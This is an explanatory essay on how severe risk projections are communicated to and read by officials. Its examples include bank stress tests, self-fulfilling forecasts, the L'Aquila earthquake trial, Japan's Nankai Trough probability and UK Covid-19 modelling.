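Research on how officials read severe scenarios relies more on self-reports. In *Science-policy*, Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues surveyed the officials who represent their governments year-round in the United Nations climate convention. Among those who answered a question about emission scenarios, 16 of 19 from high-income countries said they were familiar with them, compared with 16 of 25 from other countries. More than three-quarters wanted simpler communication. One European country had based its national plans on the IPCC's scenarios from 2000 because the newer data were too complex.

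Many officials from poorer countries also wanted a "best guess" scenario, which had been deliberately left out of the 2000 set. Such a scenario would be easier to use, but it would make the severe ones easier to forget. The survey is limited because only 57 of 278 officials responded, some of them incompletely, and they rated their own familiarity instead of taking a test. Although the results appeared in 2025, the officials answered before the IPCC had published its sixth assessment.

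Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *From scientific models to decisions*, interviewed 17 scientists and 15 emergency-management officials in New Zealand. The scientists tended to describe uncertainty as a statistical distribution. The officials wanted to know what it meant for their decisions, as many ministers did when they looked at pandemic charts, and some just chose the cautious option. The cost-loss rule offers a way to answer them, for example with "The yearly risk is between 1% and 4%, and the pumps are worth hiring above 2%." The second clause adds only a few words and lets an official see why the range matters.

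### The same risk in different terms

Readers can also respond differently to two descriptions that are mathematically identical. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when it was described as leading to 400 deaths. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) found that describing outcomes as gains or losses also swayed staff at the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry.

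Some professionals also respond differently to frequencies and percentages. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. Of those who read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A frequency may bring to mind actual people who do harm. It is less clear whether it would affect a finance minister in the same way.

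The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people read it. A yearly flood risk of 3% is a 60% chance of at least one flood in thirty years. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over a period such as thirty years than over one year, but their participants were not officials. Stating the risk over the longer period is useful for a building that will stand for decades, and corrects the impression that a rare event will never happen.

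Stating a risk over many years can also lead an official to misapply the cost-loss rule. The port city's threshold of 2% is for a single year. A yearly risk of 0.1% is about 3% over thirty years, and an official who compared that 3% with the threshold would wrongly conclude that the pumps are worth buying. Thirty years of pumps would cost £300 million and prevent an average of £15 million in damage.

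## Can publishing a severe projection change the outcome it describes?

A bank supervisor has to be more careful than the port city about publishing a projection, because depositors who hear that their bank may fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The port city's announcements about flood risk don't change the weather. A projection is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely. Either effect can make a projection inaccurate even if it was accurate before publication.

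Suppose an authority announces a probability p, and people's reactions make the true probability f(p). The announcement is accurate only if:

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of f.

### A bank run, a dry reservoir and a hosepipe ban

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run if its supervisor says nothing, and each percentage point in an announced probability scares enough depositors to add 0.8 points to the risk. If the supervisor announces a probability p, the risk becomes 0.05 + 0.8p. Announcing 5% raises the risk to 9%, and announcing 9% raises it to 12.2%. The announcement is accurate only when p = 0.05 + 0.8p, which gives 25%, and publishing that number makes a run five times as likely as saying nothing.

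A drought warning, by contrast, can reduce the risk it describes. Suppose a reservoir has a 60% chance of running dry this summer if there is no warning, but residents save more water when the announced risk is higher, so that announcing a probability p changes the risk to f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing 60% cuts the risk to 30%, and the water company appears to have exaggerated. Announcing 30% leaves the risk at 45%. The accurate number is 40%, because announcing it produces a 40% risk. Announcing 60% would be more useful because it leaves a lower risk, but residents will eventually stop listening to a company that overstates the danger every summer.

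Now suppose residents ignore the number and respond only to a hosepipe ban, which the council imposes if the announced risk is at least 50%. No announced number can then be accurate, however good the company's model of the reservoir is. A number below 50% is too low because the risk stays at 60% without a ban, and a number of 50% or more is too high because the ban cuts the risk to 10%.

### When an accurate number exists

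The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Two papers in 1954 showed that this was too pessimistic by proving that an accurate public prediction exists if the reaction to it is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed limits. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon studied election polls.

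When the projection is a single probability p, the true probability f(p) must lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1. If f has no jumps, f(p) must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 1. The proof doesn't apply to the hosepipe ban because f jumps from 60% to 10% at the point where f(p) would otherwise have had to equal p.

Knowing that an accurate number exists doesn't help a forecaster find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the public's whole reaction, including how far people will believe the announcement. A small mistake about that reaction can cause a large error in the forecast. Suppose the risk of a bank run is 5% before any announcement. If each announced point adds 0.8 points to the risk, the accurate number is 25%, but if each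 adds 0.9, it is 50%. In more realistic markets, an accurate number may not exist at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

Computer scientists returned to the problem because companies and governments increasingly act on the predictions of machine-learning models. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They call a model performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes after people act on them, which is the fixed point described earlier. They also give conditions under which repeatedly retraining a model on new data makes it stable. In the bank example, publishing each new risk estimate moves the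 risk from 5% to 9% to 12.2% and eventually to 25%. In the hosepipe ban example, the estimate alternates between 60% and 10% forever.

Perdomo later showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated despite such jumps by choosing announcements at random. The water company could announce 49% in about 78% of summers and 50% in the rest. The reservoir would then run dry in about 49% of summers, in line with the average announcement. But it would run dry in 60% of the summers when the company announced 49% and in 10% of the summers when it announced 50%, so residents would learn very little from either figure. Perdomo concludes that predictions can pass demanding tests of calibration and still be poor, because those tests don't measure how much better the outcome might have been under a different announcement.

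Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve this either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning a pattern from steering people towards an outcome, and a forecaster can improve a score by doing either. Suppose the bank supervisor is scored by average squared error, where lower is better. The accurate announcement of 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19. Announcing 0% calms depositors and lowers the true risk to 5%, so the announcement is wrong but scores 0.05 because the outcome is easier to predict. In this example, the wrong announcement is also safer for the bank, but if depositors reacted more strongly, the same scoring rule could reward a forecaster for announcing that a run is certain and thereby causing it. The online essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses the general problem.

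### Why depositors overreact to a public number

The 0.8 in the bank example is invented, but economists have a good explanation for why it might be large. Banks make loans that last years, using money that depositors can withdraw at any time. Even if a bank is sound, a depositor has reason to withdraw if others are about to. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) uses a model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin to show how this affects public information.

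Each creditor has a private impression of the bank, with precision β, and everyone sees the supervisor's result, with precision α. Creditors want to judge the bank correctly, but they also want to do what other creditors do, and r measures the importance of the second aim. The weight each creditor puts on the private impression is:

β(1 − r)/(β(1 − r) + α)

If a creditor's private impression and the supervisor's result are equally precise, and creditors don't care what other creditors do (r = 0), each source gets half the weight. If r is 0.8, the private impression gets only a sixth and the supervisor's result gets the rest. The result gets more weight because every creditor knows the others have seen it, even though it is no more reliable than before. An honest but imprecise result can therefore do harm, because creditors give it more weight than its quality deserves.

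Goldstein and Sapra cite evidence from Argentina. Until 1998, its public credit registry gave lenders information only about borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total. In April that year, it announced that it would add the other 540,000 borrowers. Lenders who already had negative information about a small borrower learned nothing new, but they cut credit after the announcement, presumably because they expected other lenders to do the same.

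Disclosure can also stop banks from insuring one another. In *Stress tests and information disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner conclude that a regulator should publish nothing in normal times and only part of what it knows in bad times. In a simplified version of their model, a bank suffers a run if its assets are worth less than 1, and banks can protect themselves by pooling their assets. In a good year, three banks have assets worth 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8. The average is above 1, so as long as nobody knows which bank is weak, they can pool and all survive. If the regulator published each bank's value, the other two would refuse to pool with the weakest, and it would suffer a run.

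In a crisis, the banks' values are 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is below 1, so if the regulator publishes nothing, pooling fails and no bank survives. Publishing all three values saves only the strongest bank. If the regulator says only that the first two have passed, both survive because their average is exactly 1. This works only if creditors trust that the regulator hasn't included the third bank in the passing group. It also assumes that banks don't know their own strength, since a strong bank that did would be reluctant to pool with weaker ones. The published version, Goldstein and Leitner (2018), gives conditions under which full disclosure is best.

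### The American test of 2009 and the European test of 2010

American officials had to decide during a crisis whether to publish bank stress test results. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, weighed a small chance of causing a panic against a much larger chance of making markets somewhat better informed. He favoured release, but described this as his default presumption. Nobody had a usable estimate of how creditors would react.

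The Federal Reserve published its stress test methods on April 24, 2009, and each bank's results on May 7. No panic followed. The ten banks with shortfalls and several others raised $100 billion in common equity (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015, *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*). Only one bank, Ally Financial, had to draw on the capital the Treasury had promised.

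Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the test succeeded largely because officials had said in advance what a bank needed to pass, what a failing bank would have to do and how supervisors would respond. A credible promise of capital gives depositors less reason to withdraw before everyone else. If the promise cuts the reaction in the bank example from 0.8 to 0.2, the accurate announcement falls from 25% to about 6%, and publishing it does little harm. But the promise and the disclosure came together, so we can't tell from this episode how well disclosure would have worked alone.

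European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks on July 23, 2010. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, whereas analysts had expected up to €90 billion (The Irish Times, *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*). Allied Irish Banks (AIB) passed with €352 million more than it needed and Bank of Ireland with €933 million more, and shares in both rose by a few percent (The Irish Times, *Bank shares rise on stress tests*).

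AIB's pass assumed that the bank would raise €7.4 billion that the Irish regulator had already demanded, about 21 times the reported surplus, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*. By late November, both banks were waiting for bailouts from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

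Publication probably didn't cause the rescue, since the news was good and the shares went up. The Irish case shows the limits of reassurance. An optimistic announcement can make itself true if every depositor believes the bank is safe and leaves their money there. But it can't cover a shortfall in the bank's accounts, and investors who suspect the test was too easy have little reason to believe it. Palacio-Vera similarly argues on theoretical grounds that when people simply do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, the main obstacle to a correct public prediction is getting people to believe the forecaster.

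### How markets react to the results

Flannery and colleagues examined nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Federal Reserve published stress test results. Earlier studies had averaged the changes in banks' share prices, which hides the effect when good news for one bank cancels out bad news for another. Flannery and colleagues therefore measured the size of each change regardless of direction, after removing the part that general market movements would explain.

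In the three days around an announcement, tested banks' shares moved by 2.75% on average. The moves were larger than usual on all nine dates, and significantly so on seven. Shares in large banks outside the test moved by 2.38%, which suggests that investors also learned something about the industry as a whole. But the price of insurance against a bank's default changed significantly more than usual only in 2009. Flannery and colleagues think this may be because the severe scenarios seemed very unlikely in later years.

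Flannery and colleagues also looked for the harms that theory predicts. Tested banks didn't cut their lending to or borrowing from each other, which they might have done if disclosure had destroyed their ability to share risks. Stock analysts didn't stop covering the banks or make worse forecasts. These results are good evidence that routine disclosure is fairly safe in calm times but weak evidence about a panic because, as Flannery and colleagues acknowledge, few banks failed the tests after 2009 and conditions were mostly benign. A change in share prices also doesn't show whether investors reacted to the bank's health or to what they expected other investors to do. The Argentine study could separate these two reactions because some lenders already had the information.

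Staying silent also has consequences once people expect an announcement. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a Covid-19 exercise, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti's *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* warned that anything short of full transparency risked instability. A supervisor who publishes every year and then stops leaves depositors guessing why. So in the bank example, the 5% risk under silence applies only if nobody expected a number to be published. Supervisors therefore have reason to settle their disclosure policy before a crisis, when the decision reveals nothing about the banks.

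### Warnings that prevent the event

If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the outcome can't show that the warning was right. Suppose a water company says the reservoir has a 60% chance of running dry if nobody saves water and a 10% chance if everybody does. Everybody saves water, and the reservoir lasts the summer. A critic says the risk was 10% whether or not people saved water. Both gave the reservoir a 90% chance of lasting if everybody saved water, so the outcome doesn't show which of them was right. The same problem arises whenever a projected wave of disease fails to appear, as with some British projections for the Omicron variant of Covid-19.

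A long record of forecasts doesn't remove the difficulty. If the company issues a hundred warnings of 60% and people's reactions halve the risk each time, about 30 reservoirs run dry and the company looks badly calibrated. Medicine has a similar problem, since doctors often estimate a patient's risk in order to reduce it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that acting on predictions can make a model's measured performance worse. If a hospital then retrains the model on patients whom doctors treated successfully, the model may underestimate the risk that similar patients face without treatment.

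The company can avoid part of this by publishing both conditional projections, 60% without savings and 10% with them. If a is the share of residents who save water, the overall risk is:

0.6 × (1 − a) + 0.1 × a = 0.6 − 0.5a

In the drought example, a equals the announced probability. In the hosepipe ban example, a jumps from 0 to 1 when the announced probability reaches 50%. The announcement affects a but not the 60% or the 10%, so a pair of projections can be accurate even for the hosepipe ban, where no single number can be. The company no longer has to predict how residents will react to its statement.

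Conditional projections are still hard to check, because only one of the conditions can come true. Analysts can look for towns that didn't save water, or test an intermediate step, such as whether consumption fell as much as the company assumed. Some readers also need the overall risk. A hospital deciding whether to order water tankers needs to know how likely the taps are to run dry, which depends on how many residents will cut back. Newspapers may also print the 60% without its condition.

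The method helps least with a bank run. "5% if nobody panics and 85% if everybody does" is accurate in the example, but each depositor still has to guess what the others will do, and the 85% is alarming. Stating what the supervisor will do is more useful. Goldstein and Sapra recommend that supervisors publish bad news together with credible corrective action, such as access to emergency loans for a bank that is solvent but short of cash. "The bank would be $2 billion short in a severe recession, and the Treasury will provide whatever it can't raise by November" gives depositors much less reason to run than the shortfall alone would.

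## What follows when a published warning proves wrong?

A drought warning can look wrong because residents responded to it by saving water. Preparing for an earthquake or a tornado doesn't prevent it, so errors in predicting these hazards are easier to study. Officials can reassure people just before a disaster, or warn them about one that never comes. One reassurance in Italy led to manslaughter convictions. False alarms seldom lead to court cases, but they may make people slower to act on the next warning.

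### The reassurance at L'Aquila

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), an international review for the Italian government, reports that schools evacuated their pupils after tremors that spring. A local laboratory technician issued his own earthquake predictions, based on radon gas, and at least two were false alarms. On March 30, a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck, the strongest so far.

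Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called the government's Major Risks Commission to meet in L'Aquila the next day. In a wiretapped phone call, he described the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told an interviewer that the small tremors made a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy. Most experts consider this false. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* quotes him as saying "there is no danger", and Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* recalls his notorious suggestion of a glass of wine.

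The commission itself was more careful, finding no reason to treat a series of small earthquakes as "a sure precursor of a strong event". This was correct, but it did not mean that residents were safe. Suppose a series of tremors raises the daily chance of a severe earthquake from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The earthquake will almost certainly not come tomorrow, but the risk is a hundred times higher than usual. Jordan and colleagues explain that short-term probabilities can vary this much while staying below 1% a day.

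A risk of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low to justify emptying a city for weeks. But a family in an old stone house might sensibly spend a night in the car after a tremor, since this is a small inconvenience and could save their lives. Many people in L'Aquila habitually went outside after tremors.

At 3:32 am on April 6, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Two smaller shocks had come in the hours before it. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have left their homes, but stayed inside because officials had reassured them.

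### What the courts punished

In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He convicted them for assessing the risk carelessly and leaving residents certain that no strong earthquake was coming. He reasoned that science can't rule out an earthquake if it can't predict one. Scientists around the world protested that he had punished the defendants for failing to predict the earthquake, but Billi agreed in his written reasons that nobody could have predicted it, according to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*.

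Billi also had to decide whether the reassurance had caused the deaths. He compared what each victim had done in earlier tremors with what they did after hearing about the meeting. He excluded some deaths, including that of an elderly woman who always slept near her door and whose roof collapsed too quickly for her to escape. This was a serious attempt to establish causation, but it relied on grieving relatives' memories of the victims' decisions.

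In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths in the case and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The final result depended largely on what each defendant had told the public. In Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey called the result appropriate because the scientists' analysis was technically correct. She added that a correct prediction is not a good one if people don't use it correctly. The experts' record is somewhat worse than the acquittals suggest. Scotti quotes minutes of the meeting that describe a rise in magnitude within the same series as "extremely unlikely", and some of the defendants gave very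 reassuring interviews afterwards.

Even careful wording might have been misunderstood. The writer David Wolman, quoted in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014), argued that scientists remember an "improbable" event can still happen, while other people take the word to mean it won't. A statement that the risk had risen but was still below 1% a day would have been harder to mistake for an all-clear.

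### A flood forecast without its margin

A forecast can also reassure people by accident. For weeks before the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997, the National Weather Service predicted a crest of 49 feet. The river reached 54 feet, and 50,000 people in Grand Forks and the town across the river had to leave their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007).

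The 49-foot figure was the higher of two in the official outlook, and neither came with a margin of error. The political scientist Roger Pielke, quoted in *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, found that some people took it as the exact height and others as a maximum. A local newspaper printed it as a maximum. Some decision-makers allowed for error, but their guesses at its size ranged from one foot to six.

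The statistician Nate Silver later put the levees at 51 feet and the usual margin of error for such forecasts at nine feet in either direction. If nine forecasts in ten fell within that margin, and errors followed a normal distribution, the chance that the river would rise above the levees was about 36%. The crest was well within the margin, so the forecast was not unusually bad. But a one in three chance that the river will rise above the levees calls for very different preparations from a forecast of 49 feet. If the odds had been published, the towns could have raised the levees further and more households could have bought flood insurance.

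### Japan's 80% earthquake

Japan's government has for years published a high probability of a major earthquake in the Nankai Trough without knowing whether the figure is right. The trough runs along the country's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. An earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 there could kill several hundred thousand people, according to Fortune (2025). In 2013, a government committee put the chance of one within 30 years at 60% to 70%. The estimate rose to 70% to 80% in 2018 and about 80% in January 2025 (China Daily, 2025), because time had passed without an earthquake.

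The number depends on a model that the committee doesn't use for other ocean trenches. The model assumes that a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one takes longer to arrive. The evidence for it comes from Murotsu, a port where the ground rises in each great earthquake. Researchers use old records of the harbour's depth to estimate how far the ground rose.

Suppose the documents show that an early earthquake raised the port by 1.8 metres and that the next came 150 years later. Strain then builds up at a rate equivalent to 12 millimetres of uplift a year. If the latest earthquake, in 1946, raised the port by 1.2 metres, the next is due after 100 years, in 2046. But if the early uplift was 1.5 metres, the rate is 10 millimetres a year and the next earthquake is due in 2066. An error of 30 centimetres in an old harbour record would therefore move the expected date out of a forecast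 period of 2025 to 2055.

The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports that critics have long pointed out that the documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground. The ordinary method, which uses only the intervals between earthquakes, gives a much lower probability. The journalist Keiichi Ozawa reported that seismologists wanted to show a lower figure in 2013, but that disaster-prevention officials resisted because they feared it would weaken support for preparations.

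Their fear was understandable, but the high number puts other regions at a disadvantage. If the committee uses one method for the Nankai Trough and another elsewhere, comparing the results exaggerates the difference in danger. A town on another coast may then receive too little money to strengthen its buildings, and its residents may feel safer than they are.

In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the island of Kyushu, Japan's weather agency issued its first advisory for a Nankai Trough megaquake. It estimated the chance of a megaquake in the following week at one in several hundred, compared with about one in a thousand in an ordinary week. Some towns closed their beaches, railways slowed trains, and tourists cancelled hotel bookings at the height of the summer holidays. No megaquake followed, and the agency ended the advisory after a week.

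At such odds, almost every advisory will pass without a megaquake, so precautions have to be easy enough for people to repeat. Checking an evacuation route is easier to repeat than closing a resort in August.

In September 2025, the committee replaced "about 80%" with two ranges. The special model, allowing for errors in the uplift data, now gives 60% to 94.5% or higher, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). The ordinary method gives 20% to 50%. The committee could not say which was better. The Star's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough* (2025) notes that the revision did not mean the danger had grown.

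The mayor of Shizuoka called the gap between the ranges "extremely confusing", and the mayor of Tokoname expressed similar concern, according to Tokyo Weekender. The committee could have reduced the confusion by explaining which decisions the gap affects. Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) notes that both ranges fall in the highest of the committee's three risk categories, so a household on the coast should fix its bookshelves to the wall either way. The gap matters more to an insurer setting a premium or a ministry dividing money between regions.

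### How strong is the "cry wolf" effect?

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms, and forecasters warn of roughly seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. If false alarms made people ignore warnings altogether, the system would be nearly useless.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for differences such as tornado strength, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They used real casualty counts but didn't observe whether anybody ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons.

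Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour by surveying people within a month of a warning. In counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people had taken protective action were about 18% lower. If half the population would otherwise act, this reduces the share to 45%.

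Oddly, people in those counties didn't think they had more false alarms, and nearly two-thirds of all respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area. It is hard to see how people can lose patience with false alarms they haven't noticed. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect in four surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, and the actual share in their county did not predict whether they had taken shelter. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. People mostly felt relieved after a false alarm. However, respondents were recalling their own behaviour, and the actual share of false alarms averaged 87%, which is too high for the surveys to show much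 about what happens when false alarms are rare.

People's trust in the National Weather Service depends on missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. An agency therefore can't protect its reputation simply by warning less often.

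LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect of false alarms in a later version of their road-salting experiment. A computer advised students whether to salt, and the rate of false alarms varied between groups. Students followed the advice less often and made worse decisions when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the effect was moderate.

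Part of that effect reflected good judgment by the students. In this version, salting was worthwhile only above a 20% chance of freezing, but the computer with the most false alarms recommended it from 10%, so students were right to ignore some of its advice.

Reducing false alarms slightly below the 64% level did not significantly improve students' decisions, but showing them the probability of freezing did. Their decisions cost an average of $1,050 a night with the best advice alone, $1,033 with advice that had fewer false alarms, and $991 with the best advice plus the probability. A student who sees a 25% chance of freezing has less reason to feel misled when the night turns out warm.

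The studies suggest that the cry wolf effect is real but moderate, at least for tornadoes. It may be stronger when the alarm comes from a fault. In Carnation, Washington, evacuation sirens went off repeatedly without cause, and Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else there. A false tornado warning usually follows a real storm, whereas a malfunctioning siren gives people no information about danger.

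If false alarms only moderately reduce how many people act on warnings, they are a weak reason to issue fewer warnings. Suppose an agency warns of 70% of tornadoes and 45% of people act on a warning, so 31.5% of those in a tornado's path are protected. The agency then requires stronger evidence before it warns, which cuts its false alarm rate by ten percentage points and raises the share of people who act to 50%. If it now warns of only 60% of tornadoes, the protected share falls to 30%. The change protects more people only if the agency still warns of more than 63% of tornadoes.

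Simmons and Sutter likewise found no gain from accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms. Since 2012, the National Weather Service has nevertheless put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. A smaller share of warnings are now false alarms, but a smaller share of tornadoes are detected in advance, and people have less time to take shelter.

### What blame teaches the next adviser

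Advisers also have to consider what an error would do to them. Let F be the blame an adviser expects for a false alarm, M the blame for a missed disaster, and p the probability of the disaster. The adviser expects less blame from warning than from staying silent when:

p > F/(F + M)

If a missed disaster brings 99 times as much blame as a false alarm, an adviser minimizes expected blame by warning whenever the probability of disaster is above 1%. If both bring the same blame, the threshold is 50%. Neither threshold depends on what protection costs the public. In the port city, where hiring pumps was worthwhile above a flood risk of 2%, an adviser using the 1% threshold would warn too often, and one using the 50% threshold would warn far too rarely.

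The Japanese officials' resistance to a lower figure fits this pattern. An official who publishes 20% shortly before a megaquake will face furious questions, but an estimate of 80% can stand for decades without anyone proving it wrong. When a danger passes quickly, officials can instead be blamed for overstating it, as happened after the British worst case for swine flu in 2009 did not occur.

Advisers who fear prosecution may also protect themselves with vague language instead of giving an honest estimate, or refuse to speak at all. The statement "A strong earthquake is unlikely but cannot be excluded" is safe to make on any day, so it doesn't help a family decide where to sleep that night. In an interview published by Scienza in rete, an Italian geologist described fear after the L'Aquila trial, and confusion among scientists, officials and citizens about their roles.

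Later civil cases have made the legal risk harder to judge. One court in L'Aquila ordered the government to compensate victims' families because De Bernardinis's statements had influenced residents' behaviour. In another case, described in L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*, judges blamed the deaths of seven students on the students' own decisions and denied their families compensation.

Jordan and colleagues recommended that governments regularly publish short-term earthquake probabilities and use costs and benefits to agree in advance on the probability that triggers each level of alert. Under such a system, an adviser who reports a probability of 0.1% can defend that report whether or not an earthquake follows. Bertolaso had appointed their commission, but its advice would also have constrained him, since a standing procedure makes it harder to call a meeting to calm the public.

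Italy reworded its civil protection law in 2012 and later reorganised the Major Risks Commission. The 2012 wording defined prediction as identifying probable risk scenarios and, where possible, issuing alerts. Scotti thinks it would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction had it been in force in 2009. The new wording should make it easier for scientists to give an honest estimate of a small risk, but it also weakens one deterrent against telling frightened people that they are in no danger.

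## What did pandemic modelling show about the route from modeller to minister?

In L'Aquila, the experts' view reached the public through one meeting and a few interviews. British pandemic projections usually took a longer route, which the former judge Heather Hallett describes in the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). University teams ran the models, and a committee called SPI-M-O compared their results and wrote a joint statement. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) combined this statement with evidence from other fields. The government's chief scientific adviser and England's chief medical officer then briefed ministers. The conditions attached to a projection could be left out at any of these steps, or later in a press conference or a newspaper.

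### The swine flu worst case of 2009

When a new strain of influenza reached Britain in 2009, health officials planned around a reasonable worst case, the British term for a severe scenario that is plausible enough to prepare for but is not a forecast. In July, the government's reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths, but fewer than 500 people eventually died.

Like the Bank of England's disorderly Brexit scenario, a reasonable worst case can be less likely than it looks because it combines several bad outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that infection spreads as widely as planners assume and a 10% chance that the disease is as deadly as they assume. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. Early estimates of a disease's fatality rate also tend to be too high because doctors find the sickest patients first.

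The 65,000 figure was still reasonable for deciding how much medicine to stock, but it was a bad guide to what would probably happen, which is how many people took it.

Deirdre Hine reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic for the government in 2010 and recommended that ministers receive a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". According to Hallett, this is why SAGE gave ministers a single agreed view during the Covid-19 pandemic.

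### Report 9 and the 510,000 deaths

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which compared ways of slowing Covid-19. It projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if the government took no action and people went on meeting each other as usual, even as the hospitals filled up.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* says the government was already working with a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of people caught the virus. That would be about 54 million people, so 510,000 deaths would mean the virus killed nearly 1% of those it infected.

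Ferguson's team used CovidSim, an agent-based model they had adapted from one for pandemic influenza. It places simulated people on a detailed map of where the population lives and lets them infect each other at home, school, university and work. The modellers can then simulate isolating the sick, quarantining their households, closing schools or reducing other contacts. In one strategy, the strictest measures switch on and off depending on the weekly number of new intensive-care cases.

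Report 9 concluded that Britain would need several measures at once. The government announced voluntary restrictions on the day of publication and a mandatory lockdown a week later. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, say the model behind the report played an important part in moving policy from herd immunity to suppression.

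Imperial did not publish the code with Report 9, so outsiders could not check a program that had influenced the decision to lock down the country. The version it released later had been revised. Edeling and colleagues also obtained the original code and reproduced the report's results exactly on one cloud-computing service, but could not do so on a Linux machine. Other researchers reproduced the results too, so it is unlikely that the headline numbers depended on one particular computer. But these reproductions show only that the code gives the same outputs from the same inputs, many of which were guesses.

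CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Edeling and colleagues varied 60 of them, with advice from the Imperial team, and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, drawing new values for the 19 parameters each time. Both scenarios assumed that Britain would suppress the virus, so they did not test the projection of 510,000 deaths from an unmitigated epidemic.

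Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario, and the revised program gives 9,500. The average across the new runs was almost twice as high, and the least likely results were five or six times Report 9's figure. The model also magnified uncertainty, so inputs that typically varied by 10% around their averages produced death counts that varied by about 30% in this scenario and 20% in the other.

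Three parameters accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One was the time between infection and becoming infectious. The other two, how much social distancing reduces contacts and how soon sick people start to isolate, depend more on behaviour and policy than on the virus.

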